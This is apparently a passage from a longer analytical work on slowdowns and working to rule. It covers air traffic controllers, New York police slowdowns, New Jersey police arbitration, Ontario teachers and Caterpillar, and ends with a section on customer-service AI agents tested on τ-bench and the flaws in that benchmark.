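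The FAA's reply to Lyman in 1967 could support this view. No airliners had collided in mid-air during 1966, and reports of near misses had fallen from 565 in 1965 to 463, although flights had increased by 19 per cent.

A year without a collision is weak evidence of safety. If collisions happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in a given year is e⁻ʳ. That chance is 37 per cent at an average of one collision a year, and still 5 per cent at three. Controllers could therefore take a serious risk for several years without seeing anything go wrong, and each safe day would make the practice look more reasonable.

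Early in 1967, a jet approaching Dayton on instruments collided with a small plane flying under visual rules, killing all 25 people on the jet and the other pilot, *Time* reported. In July another airliner hit a small plane over North Carolina, killing 82 people, according to NYPAN's *The US Is Facing a Growing Air Safety Crisis*. The collisions may not have involved controllers' shortcuts, but they show that the clean record of 1966 proved little.

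The fall in near-miss reports is not much better evidence. If Lyman was right that controllers kept quiet to avoid trouble, the number of reports depended on their willingness to report as well as on the number of near misses.

A minimum distance also gives people time to correct mistakes. The NTSB later investigated a near-collision over Michigan between two wide-body airliners, in which one captain had to swerve so sharply that 24 people were hurt. The board blamed a radar controller who had not applied the prescribed separation when he first noticed the conflict and had let secondary duties distract him. Although this was one person's lapse rather than an accepted shortcut, routinely working below the minimum leaves controllers and pilots less room for such lapses.

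Closer spacing between aircraft let airlines sell more flights and got passengers to their destinations sooner, but nobody charged either group for the added danger. Nobody told the passengers that the timetable might depend on breaches of a safety rule, and a controller whose aircraft collided could expect the blame. The quotas of 1969 made part of this trade-off visible, because airlines had to give up flights they wanted to run.

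Wider spacing creates its own dangers if nobody limits traffic, because aircraft that cannot land have to circle in crowded airspace. In January 1969, the FAA began holding flights to New York at their departure airports whenever it expected delays of more than an hour. Kraus and Hubbard write that this did little or nothing to shorten the delays, but it cut the time aircraft spent circling to an hour or less. PATCO's campaign could have made the final approach safer while increasing the danger to aircraft circling before it.

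Whether the shortcuts were good judgment therefore depends on how often controllers took them, in what weather, and how many miles they cut from the required spacing between aircraft. The figures from 1967 and 1968 are too poor to settle the question. PATCO later pressed for a programme, run by NASA, for reporting near accidents. Such reports can reveal a dangerous habit before it kills anyone, if controllers can admit to breaking a rule without being punished.

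## New York police slowdowns of 1997 and 2014–15

For seven weeks in the winter of 2014–15, New York City Police Department (NYPD) officers issued about half as many criminal summonses as they had a year earlier, and reports of serious crime did not rise. In 1997, NYPD officers had also written fewer tickets for nine months, with little effect on serious crime. Slowdowns by railway staff, postal workers and air traffic controllers had reduced services the public wanted, so any fall in output was a loss to somebody. A summons is only a means of keeping order, and a city may issue thousands fewer without becoming less safe.

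### What the officers withheld

A criminal summons orders someone to appear in court over a minor offence such as drinking in public. Officers see far more of these offences than they act on, and the law lets them choose when to act. A Manhattan Institute report, drawing on case studies of six New York precincts in 2000, found that officers responded to minor offences with anything from a reminder to an arrest, depending on the circumstances.

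If police followed the law to the letter, they would do more than usual. They would write a ticket for every open can of beer and every cyclist on the sidewalk, and the courts would soon fill up. New York's officers instead stopped acting where the law allowed them to act but did not require it.

The Los Angeles Times' *In New York, major crime complaints fell when cops took a break* called this working to rule, because the officers, who may not legally strike, did only their most necessary duties. This fits half of the definition, since they did nothing beyond what the rules required. But the episode was closer to a go-slow, because no rule required them to leave a drinker alone and they were not applying any rule more strictly than before.

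Officers normally have to judge whether a warning would do more good than a summons for a particular person on a particular night, because no statute specifies this. During the slowdown, they mostly stopped considering the question and did nothing, though they still had to judge which cases were too serious to ignore.

### Triggers and instructions

In July 2014 an NYPD officer killed Eric Garner, an unarmed Black man, with a chokehold. A grand jury declined to indict the officer in early December, and large protests followed. Some officers believed the mayor, Bill de Blasio, supported the protesters. On 20 December a gunman killed two officers, Wenjian Liu and Rafael Ramos, in their patrol car.

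A message that circulated among officers that night urged them not to make arrests or issue summonses "unless absolutely necessary". According to TheBlaze's *Guess what has happened to arrests and citations* (2014), which relied on the New York Post, an email also told them to send at least two units to every call, whatever the patrol supervisor thought. This instruction most resembled a traditional work-to-rule because it replaced a supervisor's decision about each call with a fixed procedure that used more staff.

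The message's authorship remains unresolved. Several news outlets attributed it to the Patrolmen's Benevolent Association, a police union. The union denied writing it, according to a press report reproduced by Communities United for Police Reform, a campaign group. CBS News' *NYPD commissioner confirms slowdown by officers* reported that the police commissioner, William Bratton, said no union had given official instructions.

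The union's head, Patrick Lynch, denied that there was a slowdown. He said the numbers fell because the department had doubled up its foot patrols and patrol cars after the shootings (Michigan Public, 2015). Bratton agreed that this had lowered some of the numbers but said it could not explain most of the drop. In WNYC's *Bratton Confirms NYPD Work Slowdown* (2015), he described a widespread stoppage of "the discretionary type of activity by and large".

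The figures below, from the NYPD's weekly report for 29 December to 4 January, support Bratton. Doubling up can at most halve the number of separate patrols. If each double patrol wrote only as many tickets as a single one had, the total would fall by at most half, but it fell by more than nine-tenths.

| Measure | Same week a year earlier | Slowdown week | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Parking summonses | 16,008 | 1,191 | −93% |
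| Moving-traffic summonses | 9,349 | 749 | −92% |
| Criminal summonses | 4,077 | 347 | −91% |
| Drink-driving arrests | 213 | 70 | −67% |
| All arrests | 5,448 | 2,401 | −56% |
| Arrests for major crimes | 568 | 472 | −17% |
| Complaints of major crimes | 2,003 | 1,891 | −6% |

Officers cut back most on the work where they had the most discretion. NBC New York reported that they wrote 48 tickets for public drinking that week, compared with 1,061 a year before, but continued to answer emergency calls.

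Protest was probably not the officers' only motive. Some told the New York Post that they felt betrayed by de Blasio and feared for their safety, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NYPD told not to turn backs on mayor again*. An officer who stayed in the car because a gunman had just murdered two colleagues was being cautious rather than taking industrial action, and no figures show how much of the slowdown was caution and how much was protest.

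The slowdown soon weakened. WNYC found that officers made more arrests in the week from 5 January than in the previous two weeks combined. Police Magazine, again relying on the New York Post, reported that precincts had to hand in sheets counting the arrests and summonses on each shift, and that commanders were refusing leave until summonses increased. Commanders can restore the number of summonses this way, but they cannot tell from the count whether officers are writing the right ones. An officer who needs a summons to get a day off may write one when a warning would have been enough.

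### The 2017 estimate

Sullivan and O'Keeffe (2017), in *Evidence that curtailing proactive policing can reduce major crime*, used the slowdown to test the "broken windows" theory, which Bratton had promoted in New York since 1994. According to the theory, police who act against minor disorder also prevent serious crime, because they show that somebody is enforcing the law. This is hard to test because police concentrate where they expect crime, so heavy enforcement and high crime occur together whatever effect each has on the other. In December 2014, however, enforcement changed for political reasons that had little to do with the crime rate.

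The two political scientists obtained weekly reports for the city's precincts through freedom of information requests. They counted complaints of seven major crimes: murder, rape, robbery, felony assault, burglary, grand larceny and car theft. They then compared the slowdown, which they dated from 30 November to 18 January, with the same weeks a year earlier. Without its statistical adjustments, their measure is

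*R* = (*W*₁ ÷ *Y*₁) ÷ (*W*₀ ÷ *Y*₀)

where *W* is the average number of complaints a week in the seven-week winter window and *Y* is the average for the rest of the year. The subscript 1 stands for 2014–15 and 0 for 2013–14. Dividing by *Y* allows for any general rise or fall in crime between the two years. If *R* is below 1, the winter of the slowdown had less crime than the previous year's pattern would predict.

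The average precinct received 28.2 complaints a week in the first winter and 25.6 in the second, a fall of 9.5 per cent. But crime was already falling, and major crime fell by 4.6 per cent in 2014, according to a City of New York transcript. Adjusting for that drop (0.905 / 0.954) gives an *R* of about 0.95, so roughly half of the fall in complaints was part of the existing trend. Sullivan and O'Keeffe's main model, which also adjusts for weather and precinct characteristics, gave 0.945, a fall of 5.5 per cent. Across their models, the fall ranged from about 3 to 6 per cent. Criminal summonses fell by 53 per cent on the same measure.

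Felony assaults and burglaries each fell by more than 11 per cent and grand larcenies by about 5 per cent. Robberies rose by almost 8 per cent, though this could have been chance. Sullivan and O'Keeffe concluded from the overall decline that aggressive enforcement of minor laws provokes more serious crime. They suggested in the *Los Angeles Times* article that this might be because arrests disrupt communities and cause people to lose their jobs, and because low-level enforcement takes resources away from detectives.

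Sullivan and O'Keeffe estimated that the slowdown led to about 2,100 fewer complaints of major crime in all. In their main model, the slowdown accounts for about 113 fewer complaints a week, or some 790 over the seven weeks, so most of the total must come from the period after officers had returned to normal policing. The estimated fall in the seven weeks after the slowdown was 7 per cent, larger than during it. They interpreted this as a lasting benefit, but something else could equally have been reducing crime that winter.

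Complaints also measure only reported crime. New Yorkers may have reported less to a police force that was visibly doing less, and officers may have recorded less of what they heard. Sullivan and O'Keeffe tried to allow for this by adjusting for complaints of minor offences, and the result held, but they could not entirely rule out under-reporting. Complaints of lesser crimes fell by more than 7 per cent, which could reflect less reporting or less crime.

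### The reanalysis

Sullivan and O'Keeffe had no comparison group, because the slowdown affected the whole city. Their method therefore assumes that nothing else made the winter of 2014–15 different from the one before. Chalfin, Mitre-Becerril and Williams tested this assumption in *Does Proactive Policing Really Increase Major Crime?* (2021), using public data from 2006 to 2019. They first reproduced the original result, finding a fall of about 50 per cent in summonses and 7 per cent in major crime.

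They then applied the same calculation to eleven other pairs of years, none of which included a new slowdown. A reliable method would rarely have shown an effect in those years, but this one showed a statistically significant change in major crime in six of the eleven pairs. Crime in a single city evidently varies more from one winter to the next than the model allows for.

In an earlier draft, Chalfin and colleagues argued that the real probability of getting such a result by chance was about 0.55, rather than below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. That goes too far, because it treats every significant change as equal to the one in 2014–15, which is the largest fall of the twelve in the later draft. Even if nothing unusual happened that winter, there was a one in twelve chance, or about 8 per cent, that its fall would be the largest. The fall is somewhat unusual, but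 not enough to support a new theory of crime.

Changes in enforcement in other years had no consistent effect on crime either. Summonses fell by 29 per cent in the winter of 2017–18 without any change in major crime. In 2015–16 they were 91 per cent higher than in the slowdown winter because officers were working normally again, and Chalfin and colleagues found no change in crime. If fewer summonses had reduced crime, the return to normal should have raised it.

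The original study suggests that crime did rebound when policing returned to normal. Sullivan and O'Keeffe compared 2015–16 with 2013–14 as a check and got an *R* of 0.986, close to no effect. Dividing this by the 0.945 for the slowdown winter implies that crime rebounded by about 4 per cent in 2015–16. The two teams used different data and adjustments, which may explain their disagreement, but the disagreement still weakens the objection that crime did not rebound.

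Chalfin and colleagues' other main test compared precincts. Some had cut their summonses by 80 per cent and others by only 10 to 20 per cent. If the slowdown had reduced crime, the precincts with the largest cuts should have had the largest falls in crime, but the correlation was almost zero. The Riverdale area of the Bronx had the deepest slowdown and one of the largest increases in crime. Dividing the city into 2,163 small census areas gave the same result.

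This test is fairer than a comparison of two winters, because a cold spell or a citywide trend affects every precinct. But it might easily miss an effect as small as the one in dispute. A typical precinct had about 180 major crimes during the slowdown, and a count that size would often change by 10 per cent from year to year by chance. If halving summonses cuts crime by 6 per cent, and the effect is proportional, a precinct that cut them by 80 per cent would have about 10 per cent less crime and one that cut them by 15 per cent about 2 per cent less. Even that difference, about 8 percentage points, is smaller than the random variation in one precinct. The result also depended on the choice of measure. When Chalfin and colleagues used crimes per resident instead of percentage changes, it varied with whether they included the precinct around Times Square, which has few residents and enormous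 crowds.

They also looked for ways less enforcement could have reduced crime. Crime fell more inside homes, where police do not patrol, than outdoors, so the drop probably wasn't caused by officers patrolling the streets more once they stopped writing tickets. Arrests for major crimes fell by about 20 per cent, so it also seems unlikely that better relations with residents helped detectives solve more cases. Neither finding rules out Sullivan and O'Keeffe's suggestion that punishing people for minor offences makes some of them more likely to commit serious ones, though seven weeks seems a short time for that to matter.

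The *Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* published the reanalysis by Chalfin and colleagues in 2024. Sullivan and O'Keeffe do not appear to have published a reply. In *Good Cop, Bad Cop*, an article in the University of Pennsylvania's *Omnia*, Chalfin called the 2017 results "not credible" and said that crime had not changed. He seems right about the claim that the slowdown reduced crime, but saying that crime did not change is too firm, because a method that cannot reliably detect a 6 per cent fall cannot rule out a small rise. A 5 per cent rise would have meant about 680 more major crimes over the seven weeks.

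### The nine-month slowdown of 1997

In 1997, New York's police slowed down over their contract. *The Effect of Police Slowdowns on Crime* (Chandrasekher, 2016) describes the episode as, to the author's knowledge, the longest documented police slowdown in American history. Officers wrote far fewer tickets of every kind, but their arrests for each type of serious crime stayed the same or increased.

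Crime rose mainly among misdemeanours and violations, the minor offences that tickets are meant to deter. Among serious crimes, only larcenies and assaults increased, and Chandrasekher considered those increases minimal. This pattern is some evidence that tickets deter a little crime.

Larceny and assault rose slightly in the first slowdown, but Sullivan and O'Keeffe (2017) estimated that they fell in the second. If tickets had a strong effect on these crimes in either direction, the crimes would probably have moved the same way both times. Small effects mixed with ordinary variation would explain the difference more easily.

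The 1997 slowdown is also an imperfect natural experiment, because enforcement was already changing before it began. The city had recently merged its transit and housing police into the NYPD and introduced broken windows policing. Chandrasekher also limits the conclusion to contract disputes, in which a union may want public support for a pay rise and officers therefore have good reason to write fewer parking tickets but keep making arrests for robbery.

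### Losing activity without losing results

Recorded police activity can therefore fall sharply while the measured outcome barely changes, even if the activity is useful. Suppose, for illustration, that 4,000 summonses a week prevent 20 major crimes. If officers stopped writing nine-tenths of them, there would be 18 more major crimes a week. New York recorded roughly 1,900 a week, so the increase would be less than 1 per cent, too small for a study of a single winter to detect.

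Some New Yorkers thought the work police cut back on had been of little use. One resident of Flatbush, in Brooklyn, told The Indypendent that everybody was more relaxed when the police gave fewer tickets. If she was right, the city had been paying officers to do work that annoyed people and prevented nothing. Managers could not have learned this from the number of summonses, because useful and useless ones are counted the same way.

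But the police deal with more than major crime. Drink-driving arrests fell by two-thirds in the week covered by the table, and the city's count of major crimes would not include any resulting crashes. It also excludes noise, blocked streets and drunkenness in parks. The increase in minor disorder in 1997 suggests that some of the harm was of kinds the 2014–15 studies were not designed to measure.

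The slowdown may also have been too short to show effects, because people used to frequent enforcement need time to notice that it has stopped and more time to change their habits. While the slowdown was still going on, Mother Jones' *NYPD slowdown not likely tell us much about broken windows* (2014) predicted that a few weeks of noisy figures from one city would settle nothing, and that researchers would need years of data from many places. Bratton said something similar afterwards. He and de Blasio continued to endorse broken windows policing, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NYPD work slowdown winds down*.

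The 1997 slowdown is less open to this objection because it lasted nine months, long enough for most people to notice a change. Evidence from elsewhere is less reassuring. Chicago's police also cut back sharply after the city released a video in 2015 of an officer killing a teenager, Laquan McDonald. Gun violence then rose a great deal, but the cause is uncertain because a legal settlement had also made each street stop more work for the officer. Scientific American's *Policing Works when It Is Done Right* reports that reduced policing led to more crime in Denver but had no clear effect on public safety in Austin or Seattle. New Jersey police who had lost pay arbitrations provide better evidence because researchers could compare them with police who had won.

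The slowdowns may have had little effect on crime mainly because officers kept doing the essential part of their job. They clearly did so in 1997, if arrests are a fair guide, and mostly did so in 2014–15. In the four weeks to 4 January, detectives made only 8 per cent fewer arrests than a year earlier, while arrests of all kinds fell by 38 per cent. But arrests for major crimes fell by 18 per cent, twice as much as complaints of those crimes, so police made about 29 arrests for every 100 complaints, compared with 32 the year before.

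That decline might have mattered if it had lasted. NBER's *What Reduced Crime in New York City* (2003) summarizes research on the 1990s which found that a 10 per cent increase in burglary arrests reduced burglaries by about 3 per cent, and the same increase in robbery arrests reduced robberies by almost 6 per cent. During those four weeks, arrests per complaint fell by about 10 per cent for both crimes. If a fall in arrests raises crime by as much as an increase reduces it, and without delay, burglaries should have risen by about 3 per cent and robberies by about 6. Both were lower than a year earlier, but normal variation between winters could easily hide effects this small.

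The best-supported explanation for the small effect on crime is that officers kept attending to serious crime, though many of the tickets may also have been useless. Officers chose which work to drop, and they mostly dropped what the public could most easily do without. Both slowdowns therefore provide evidence about the value of that work, but little evidence about what would have happened if officers had stopped using their judgment at a burglary or a domestic assault.

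David Weisburd, a criminologist at George Mason University, praised the 2017 study in a commentary quoted by the Los Angeles Times but pointed out that nobody had a detailed account of what the police were doing during the slowdown. They may have continued to watch the street corners where most crime occurred. An officer who stands on such a corner all evening and writes no tickets may prevent several robberies, but the department's weekly report would show a shift with no activity.

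## Three studies with comparison groups: New Jersey police, Ontario schools, Caterpillar

New York's police slowdown of 2014–15 affected the whole city, so researchers could compare that winter only with other winters. Studies of police in New Jersey, teachers in Ontario and factory workers at Caterpillar had a better comparison, because similar people elsewhere were working normally at the same time. Researchers found losses in all three cases, mostly too small for the people affected to notice.

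A comparison group allows for changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the police in one town solve 100 crimes a month before a pay dispute and 85 after it. If police in similar towns without a dispute go from 100 to 95 over the same months, the dispute explains only 10 of the 15 lost. In general, the effect is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀)

where *A* is the average for the group in dispute, *B* is the average for the comparison group, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for before and after. Economists call this a difference in differences. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and it is impossible if nobody escaped the dispute. Baker (2011), in *Industrial Actions in Schools*, had to leave out a ten-day general strike by Ontario's teachers in 1997 because it affected every school in the province.

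### Final-offer arbitration in New Jersey

New Jersey's police could bargain over pay but not strike. From 1978 to 1996, if a police union and its town could not agree, they usually went to final-offer arbitration. Each side proposed a pay rise, and the arbitrator had to choose one of the two. On average, the unions asked for 7.65 per cent and the towns offered 6.11 per cent.

In theory, this procedure makes winning or losing almost random. In a model by the economist Henry Farber, the arbitrator has a preferred pay rise in mind and chooses whichever side's offer is closer to it. Neither side knows that figure, but both know roughly what arbitrators tend to award. If that is 6 per cent in one town and 9 per cent in another where the police have a stronger case, the offers might be 5 and 7 per cent in the first town and 8 and 10 per cent in the second. The stronger case raises both offers,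 so the union's chance of winning stays about the same.

In *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance*, Mas (2006) used 383 of these rulings, from 255 towns and cities, to test whether police worked differently after losing. The main measure was clearances, or crimes solved by an arrest. Unions won about two-thirds of the cases, possibly because they made more cautious demands than the towns did. This doesn't bias the comparison if the towns were otherwise alike, and they seem to have been. Before the rulings, police who later lost cleared 122 crimes a month per 100,000 residents and those who later won cleared 119, a difference that could easily be chance.

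### Clearances after a win and after a loss

In the year after a ruling, monthly clearances per 100,000 residents rose by about 5 where the police won and fell by about 7 where they lost. Mas adjusted for permanent differences between towns and used 197 towns that never went to arbitration to estimate statewide trends. The gap between winners and losers grew to 15.7, or 12 per cent of the average. It took about four months to appear, perhaps because cases take time to develop, and lasted about a year.

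Clearances of assault, robbery, burglary and larceny changed, but those of murder and rape did not. Officers in New York also kept up their most serious work when they slowed down.

The evidence on crime is weaker. Reported crime rose by about 5.5 per cent in towns where the police had lost, with most of the increase in property crime, but it also rose slightly where they had won. The difference between the two groups was 18 reports per 100,000 residents, with a standard error of 19, so the comparison does not establish that losing led to more crime.

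Court records, which covered only 40 of the rulings, give some idea of the quality of police work. People arrested after a police loss were as likely to be convicted as those arrested after a win, so the winners were not simply arresting more innocent people. Among those convicted, sentences averaged 20 months and were about five months longer after a win than after a loss, allowing for the crime charged and for earlier differences between the towns. Mas suggests that police who had lost may have collected less evidence or given less of it to prosecutors. Collecting evidence involves judgment, such as deciding which witness to visit again, so the sentences are the best sign in this study that officers withheld some of their judgment.

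### The size of the disappointment

When police lost, they cleared about 10 fewer crimes a month per 100,000 residents for each percentage point between the rise they had asked for and the rise they got. If two unions both received 6 per cent, and one had asked for 7 and the other for 8, the second union's members would be expected to clear about 10 fewer than the first's. When police won, the size of their rise made no detectable difference to the number of crimes they cleared.

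This looks much like Hart and Moore's model of aggrieved parties, but people in that model compare their outcome with the best one the contract permits. Mas found that the shortfall from the expected award explained the decline better than the shortfall from the union's demand. The expected award is the average of the two offers, weighted by each side's chance of winning. If the union asks for 8 per cent and the town offers 6, a union with a two-in-three chance of winning expects 7.33 per cent and gets 1.33 points less than that if it loses. A union with a one-in-four chance expects 6.5 per cent and falls half a point short. Mas's estimates imply that, after losing, the first union's police force would clear about 15 fewer crimes a month per 100,000 residents than the second's.

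Winners and losers also differed by about 13 clearances even when the two offers were almost identical, evidently because officers minded losing regardless of the money. Hart and Moore's model predicts almost no difference in such cases, because almost no money was at stake.

### What the police study leaves open

It is uncertain how much of the 12 per cent gap came from police who lost arbitration doing less and how much from police who won doing more. Measured against the statewide trend, the losers' decline made up about three-fifths of the gap. But the end of a long dispute may itself change how people work, whoever wins, and that effect can't be measured separately because every arbitration ended in a win or a loss.

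The police also report clearances themselves, and officers with a grievance might neglect the paperwork as well as the arrests. The court records are a useful check on this. The effect of larger losses is uncertain for a different reason: the two sides' offers moved closer together over the years, so the largest losses came mostly from the early part of the period. Allowing for separate trends among winners and losers did not change the result much.

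Only about 9 per cent of police contracts went to arbitration over pay, and relations may have been unusually bad in those towns, so the findings may not apply to other towns.

More important, the study cannot separate judgment from extra effort. Mas notes that officers can reduce arrests by working less overtime, calling in sick or spending less of each shift on active policing. The number of officers did not change, but Mas has no figures for their hours. The study also includes every ruling, whether or not a union called for action, so it tests perfunctory cooperation in general rather than working to rule.

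### Ontario's elementary schools

Between 1998/99 and 2003/04, teachers worked to rule at more than 10 per cent of Ontario's schools, and about 5 per cent of schools had a strike, according to Johnson (2011) in *Do Strikes and Work-to-Rule Campaigns Change Elementary School Assessment Results?* Pupils in Grades 3 and 6, aged roughly 8 and 11, take provincial tests in reading, writing and mathematics, so Johnson could compare results at affected schools with those elsewhere.

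Teachers working to rule still taught their classes. Baker describes them arriving just before lessons began and leaving soon after they ended. They refused to attend meetings, do administrative work or supervise clubs and field trips. Refusing administrative work could disrupt report cards, and the short day probably reduced extra help for struggling pupils. Most of what teachers withheld was extra effort, and the Ontario evidence comes closer than the other two studies to measuring extra effort alone. Teachers presumably kept using gap-filling judgment in class, such as noticing that a child had not understood.

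Johnson found that work-to-rule was associated with substantially lower test results. The reductions were largest at disadvantaged schools in Grade 3 but at advantaged schools in Grade 6. The Grade 3 pattern would be expected if pupils at disadvantaged schools relied most on help outside lessons, but losing that help does not easily explain both results. Some of the variation may be chance.

The figures by grade and subject in *Disadvantaged students suffer from school strikes* (Johnson, 2020) are for strikes. They are the estimated fall, after a ten-day strike, in the pass rate, which is the percentage of pupils who meet the provincial standard. In an average school, about 20 per cent of parents had some university education. The table shows two kinds of school where that share was lower.

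| Test | 12% of parents with some university education | 7% of parents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grade 3 reading | −1.16 points | −1.91 points |
| Grade 3 mathematics | −1.64 points | −2.85 points |
| Grade 6 mathematics | −2.61 points | −4.1 points |

In a year group of 50, a fall of 2.61 points means one or two more children miss the standard. A day of work-to-rule presumably does less harm than a day without school, but a campaign can last longer than a strike.

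These estimates compare schools where parents had similar levels of education, but school boards that end up in disputes may differ from the rest in other ways. Johnson's *Collateral Damage*, an earlier version of the research, found that stoppages did more harm in Grade 6 than in Grade 3, where the overall effect was small and perhaps zero.

Baker tried to deal with this by following year groups from Grade 3 to Grade 6 and comparing how much their scores changed. Strikes of ten days or more in Grade 6 reduced the growth in mathematics scores by 29 per cent of a standard deviation, measured across year groups, and the mathematics pass rate by about 5 points. A simple comparison between schools showed that the same strikes had almost no effect. The estimates evidently depend heavily on the method, and estimates of the effects of work-to-rule could depend on it as much.

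The effects of strikes and work-to-rule are also hard to separate. Both of the long strikes behind Baker's Grade 6 result followed a work-to-rule, which lasted 19 school days at one board and 9 at the other. The work-to-rule may therefore have caused some of the apparent damage from the strikes. But some schools in the comparison group may have had a work-to-rule without a strike, which would make the strikes look less harmful than they were.

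In a later work-to-rule, which began in May 2015, members of the Elementary Teachers' Federation of Ontario refused to take part in the provincial tests or write comments on report cards. ETFO Voice's *Working-To-Rule to Protect Our Union, Our Values and Our Profession* reports that the testing office postponed the tests indefinitely four days later. As a result, nobody could use that year's scores to find out whether pupils had learned less.

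### Caterpillar machines at auction

A fault in a bulldozer can take years to appear. A bolt tightened too little may come loose long after the machine has passed inspection, and a badly painted part will rust early. Caterpillar's dispute with the United Auto Workers (UAW), the union at most of its American plants, lasted from 1991 to 1998. In *Labour Unrest and the Quality of Production*, Mas (2008) used auctions of second-hand machines to test whether those built during the dispute were worse. Buyers can see how a machine has worn and may know how others of its age have performed, so they should pay less for one they expect to break down.

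The working-paper version, *Labor Unrest and the Quality of Production* (Mas 2007), explains the method in detail. It uses more than 48,000 auction sales between 1994 and 2002. Serial numbers show where each machine was built and roughly when. Caterpillar made many of the same models in the United States and abroad, so Mas could compare American and foreign machines of the same model that were built in the same year and sold in the same year. One such group is 690B wheel dozers built in 1992 and sold in 1997. Mas tested whether the price gap between American and foreign machines changed for those built during the dispute.

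American machines made before and after the dispute sold for about 4 per cent more than their foreign equivalents, but this premium more or less disappeared for machines made during it. Estimates of the discount on those machines range from 3.5 to 6 per cent depending on the statistical model, and Mas puts it at about 5 per cent.

The result depends on matching American machines with similar foreign ones. A simpler model without this matching, which allowed for a machine's model, age and year of sale, showed no discount. If anything, American machines from the dispute sold for about 1 per cent more. This is probably because American output had fallen by about 12 per cent relative to foreign output, and scarce machines fetch higher prices even if they are worse. Matching removes most of this problem, because a shortage of one kind of dozer raises the price of all dozers of that kind, wherever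 Caterpillar built them.

Independent appraisers also gave the American machines from the dispute slightly lower ratings, with or without the matching, which a shortage would not explain. Owners were about 30 per cent more likely to resell them. But the difference in ratings was worth only about half a per cent of the price, so buyers either noticed faults that the appraisers missed or were reacting partly to reputation. The Economist had reported rumours of declining quality as early as 1993.

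The comparison has other weaknesses. Caterpillar introduced new machine tools early in the dispute, and initial problems with them could have lowered quality without any resistance from workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Workers at Caterpillar Lost a Battle, but the War Goes On* reported in April 1992 that some foreign unions had already staged brief walkouts in support of the UAW. If quality suffered at the foreign plants too, the true discount on American machines was larger than the estimate.

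### Work-to-rule, strikes and replacement workers

The UAW called off its first strike in April 1992, after five months, when Caterpillar threatened to replace the strikers permanently. For the next two years its members worked without a contract, and the union made working to rule its official policy. A second strike lasted from June 1994 to December 1995, during which Caterpillar ran its plants with office staff, new employees, temporary workers and the third of union members who crossed the picket lines.

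Mas did not estimate a separate discount for each phase, but buyers paid less for machines from nearly every year of the dispute, including 1993, when there was no long strike. Inexperienced replacement workers therefore cannot be the whole explanation. In an internal memo, the manager of the plant in Aurora, Illinois, also called its quality in July 1992 "the poorest performance in the plant's history", when the regular workforce had been back for about three months.

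Mas and another economist, Alan Krueger, found a similar pattern in Firestone tyres. According to NBER's *Labor Dispute Caused Poor Quality Products*, defects at the company's Decatur plant peaked just before a strike began and again when the strikers returned. Experienced workers with a grievance seem to have made worse tyres than their replacements did.

Machines built in 1997, the last full year of the Caterpillar dispute, sold at the normal American premium, although the workers still had no contract. This result is harder to explain. The workers may have given up resisting after the second strike failed, but the auction prices don't show whether they did.

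Of the three studies, the Caterpillar study comes closest to a workplace where staff stopped using their own judgment because their union told them to, but it does not isolate the effect of losing that judgment. If the written instructions say how tight a bolt should be, a worker who follows them exactly will tighten it properly, so a loose bolt is a sign of carelessness rather than of working to rule. Scott's example from the same company is a third kind of behaviour, in which workers gave up quicker methods of their own. A 5 per cent discount could come from any mixture of withheld judgment, carelessness and slower methods, and from the use of replacement workers in the strike years.

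### Smaller losses that were harder to see

These disputes did far less visible damage than Tokyo's train slowdowns or the air traffic jam of July 1968. One reason is that an officer who makes fewer arrests does not stop a colleague from making them, so no queues formed. Queues multiply the effect of withheld work, so a 12 per cent gap in clearances is probably a better guide to how much effort and judgment staff withheld than a three-hour delay at an airport.

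The percentages are not comparable with one another, though. A 5 per cent fall in the average price of a machine might mean that every machine was slightly worse or that one in twenty was worthless. A small percentage can also amount to a large loss. The discount was about $4,000 on a typical machine, and with roughly 100,000 machines affected, Mas estimated a total loss of at least $400 million. That is not far below the about $500 million Caterpillar saved in wages during the dispute by refusing the contract the union had signed with its competitor John Deere.

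Caterpillar would have had trouble seeing this loss in its accounts. Its sales rose 23 per cent in 1994 and its earnings rose 46 per cent, even though workers were on strike for half the year. Buyers of used machines also bore part of the cost later.

In a New Jersey town of average size, police who lost in arbitration would have solved about three fewer crimes a month, out of about 26, than if they had won. Residents could hardly have noticed the difference, and the town's negotiators may not have either. Mas calculated that a typical town could have avoided arbitration by paying at most $75,000 more over a two-year contract. If losing did raise crime by as much as he estimated, which is uncertain, the extra pay would have prevented 154 crimes at a cost of $487 each. Hiring another officer would have cost more than ten times as much per crime prevented.

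## AI agents working from written instructions

The disputes among human staff do not isolate the effect of written rules, because staff may also be refusing overtime or pressing a pay claim. AI agents do neither, so researchers can come closer to isolating that effect with them. They can give an agent a task with complete instructions, delete one sentence, run the task again and compare the results. A consistent difference must come from the missing sentence.

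Most agents combine a large language model, which reads and produces text, with a harness, software that passes instructions to the model and carries out the actions it selects. A company that uses an agent to serve customers gives it a written policy, much like a staff manual. Developers release new models every few months, so results from 2025 may not hold for models in use at the end of 2026.

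### Applying a company's policy to customers

The best-known tests of whether an agent can apply a written policy are τ-bench ("tau-bench") and its successors, made by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The agent receives the policy and tools for reading and changing a database, then deals with a customer played by another language model. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), each task in the second version, τ²-bench, calls for either a refusal or a correct action. To pass, the agent must leave the database in the right state, and what it tells the customer must meet set conditions.

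In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.5 passed 88.9 per cent of the retail tasks, 98.2 per cent of the telecom tasks and 70.1 per cent of the airline tasks. The airline score rose to 87.8 per cent after Anthropic corrected faults in the tasks and their grading.

The original airline test had serious faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of it. When the agent should refuse a request, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that ends the conversation at once passes. Princeton's *Benchmark* page on the test reports that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, so a model that failed those tasks may have read the policy correctly.

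Sierra's *τ-knowledge* describes a harder test, set in a bank, in which the agent must first find the rules among 698 documents. An average task draws on about 19 of them. When Sierra released the test in March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the best score, 25.5 per cent. Giving agents the relevant documents raised the best score only to about 40 per cent, so most failures came from applying the rules rather than finding them. GPT-5.2 was also inconsistent, passing only 9.3 per cent of the tasks on all four attempts.

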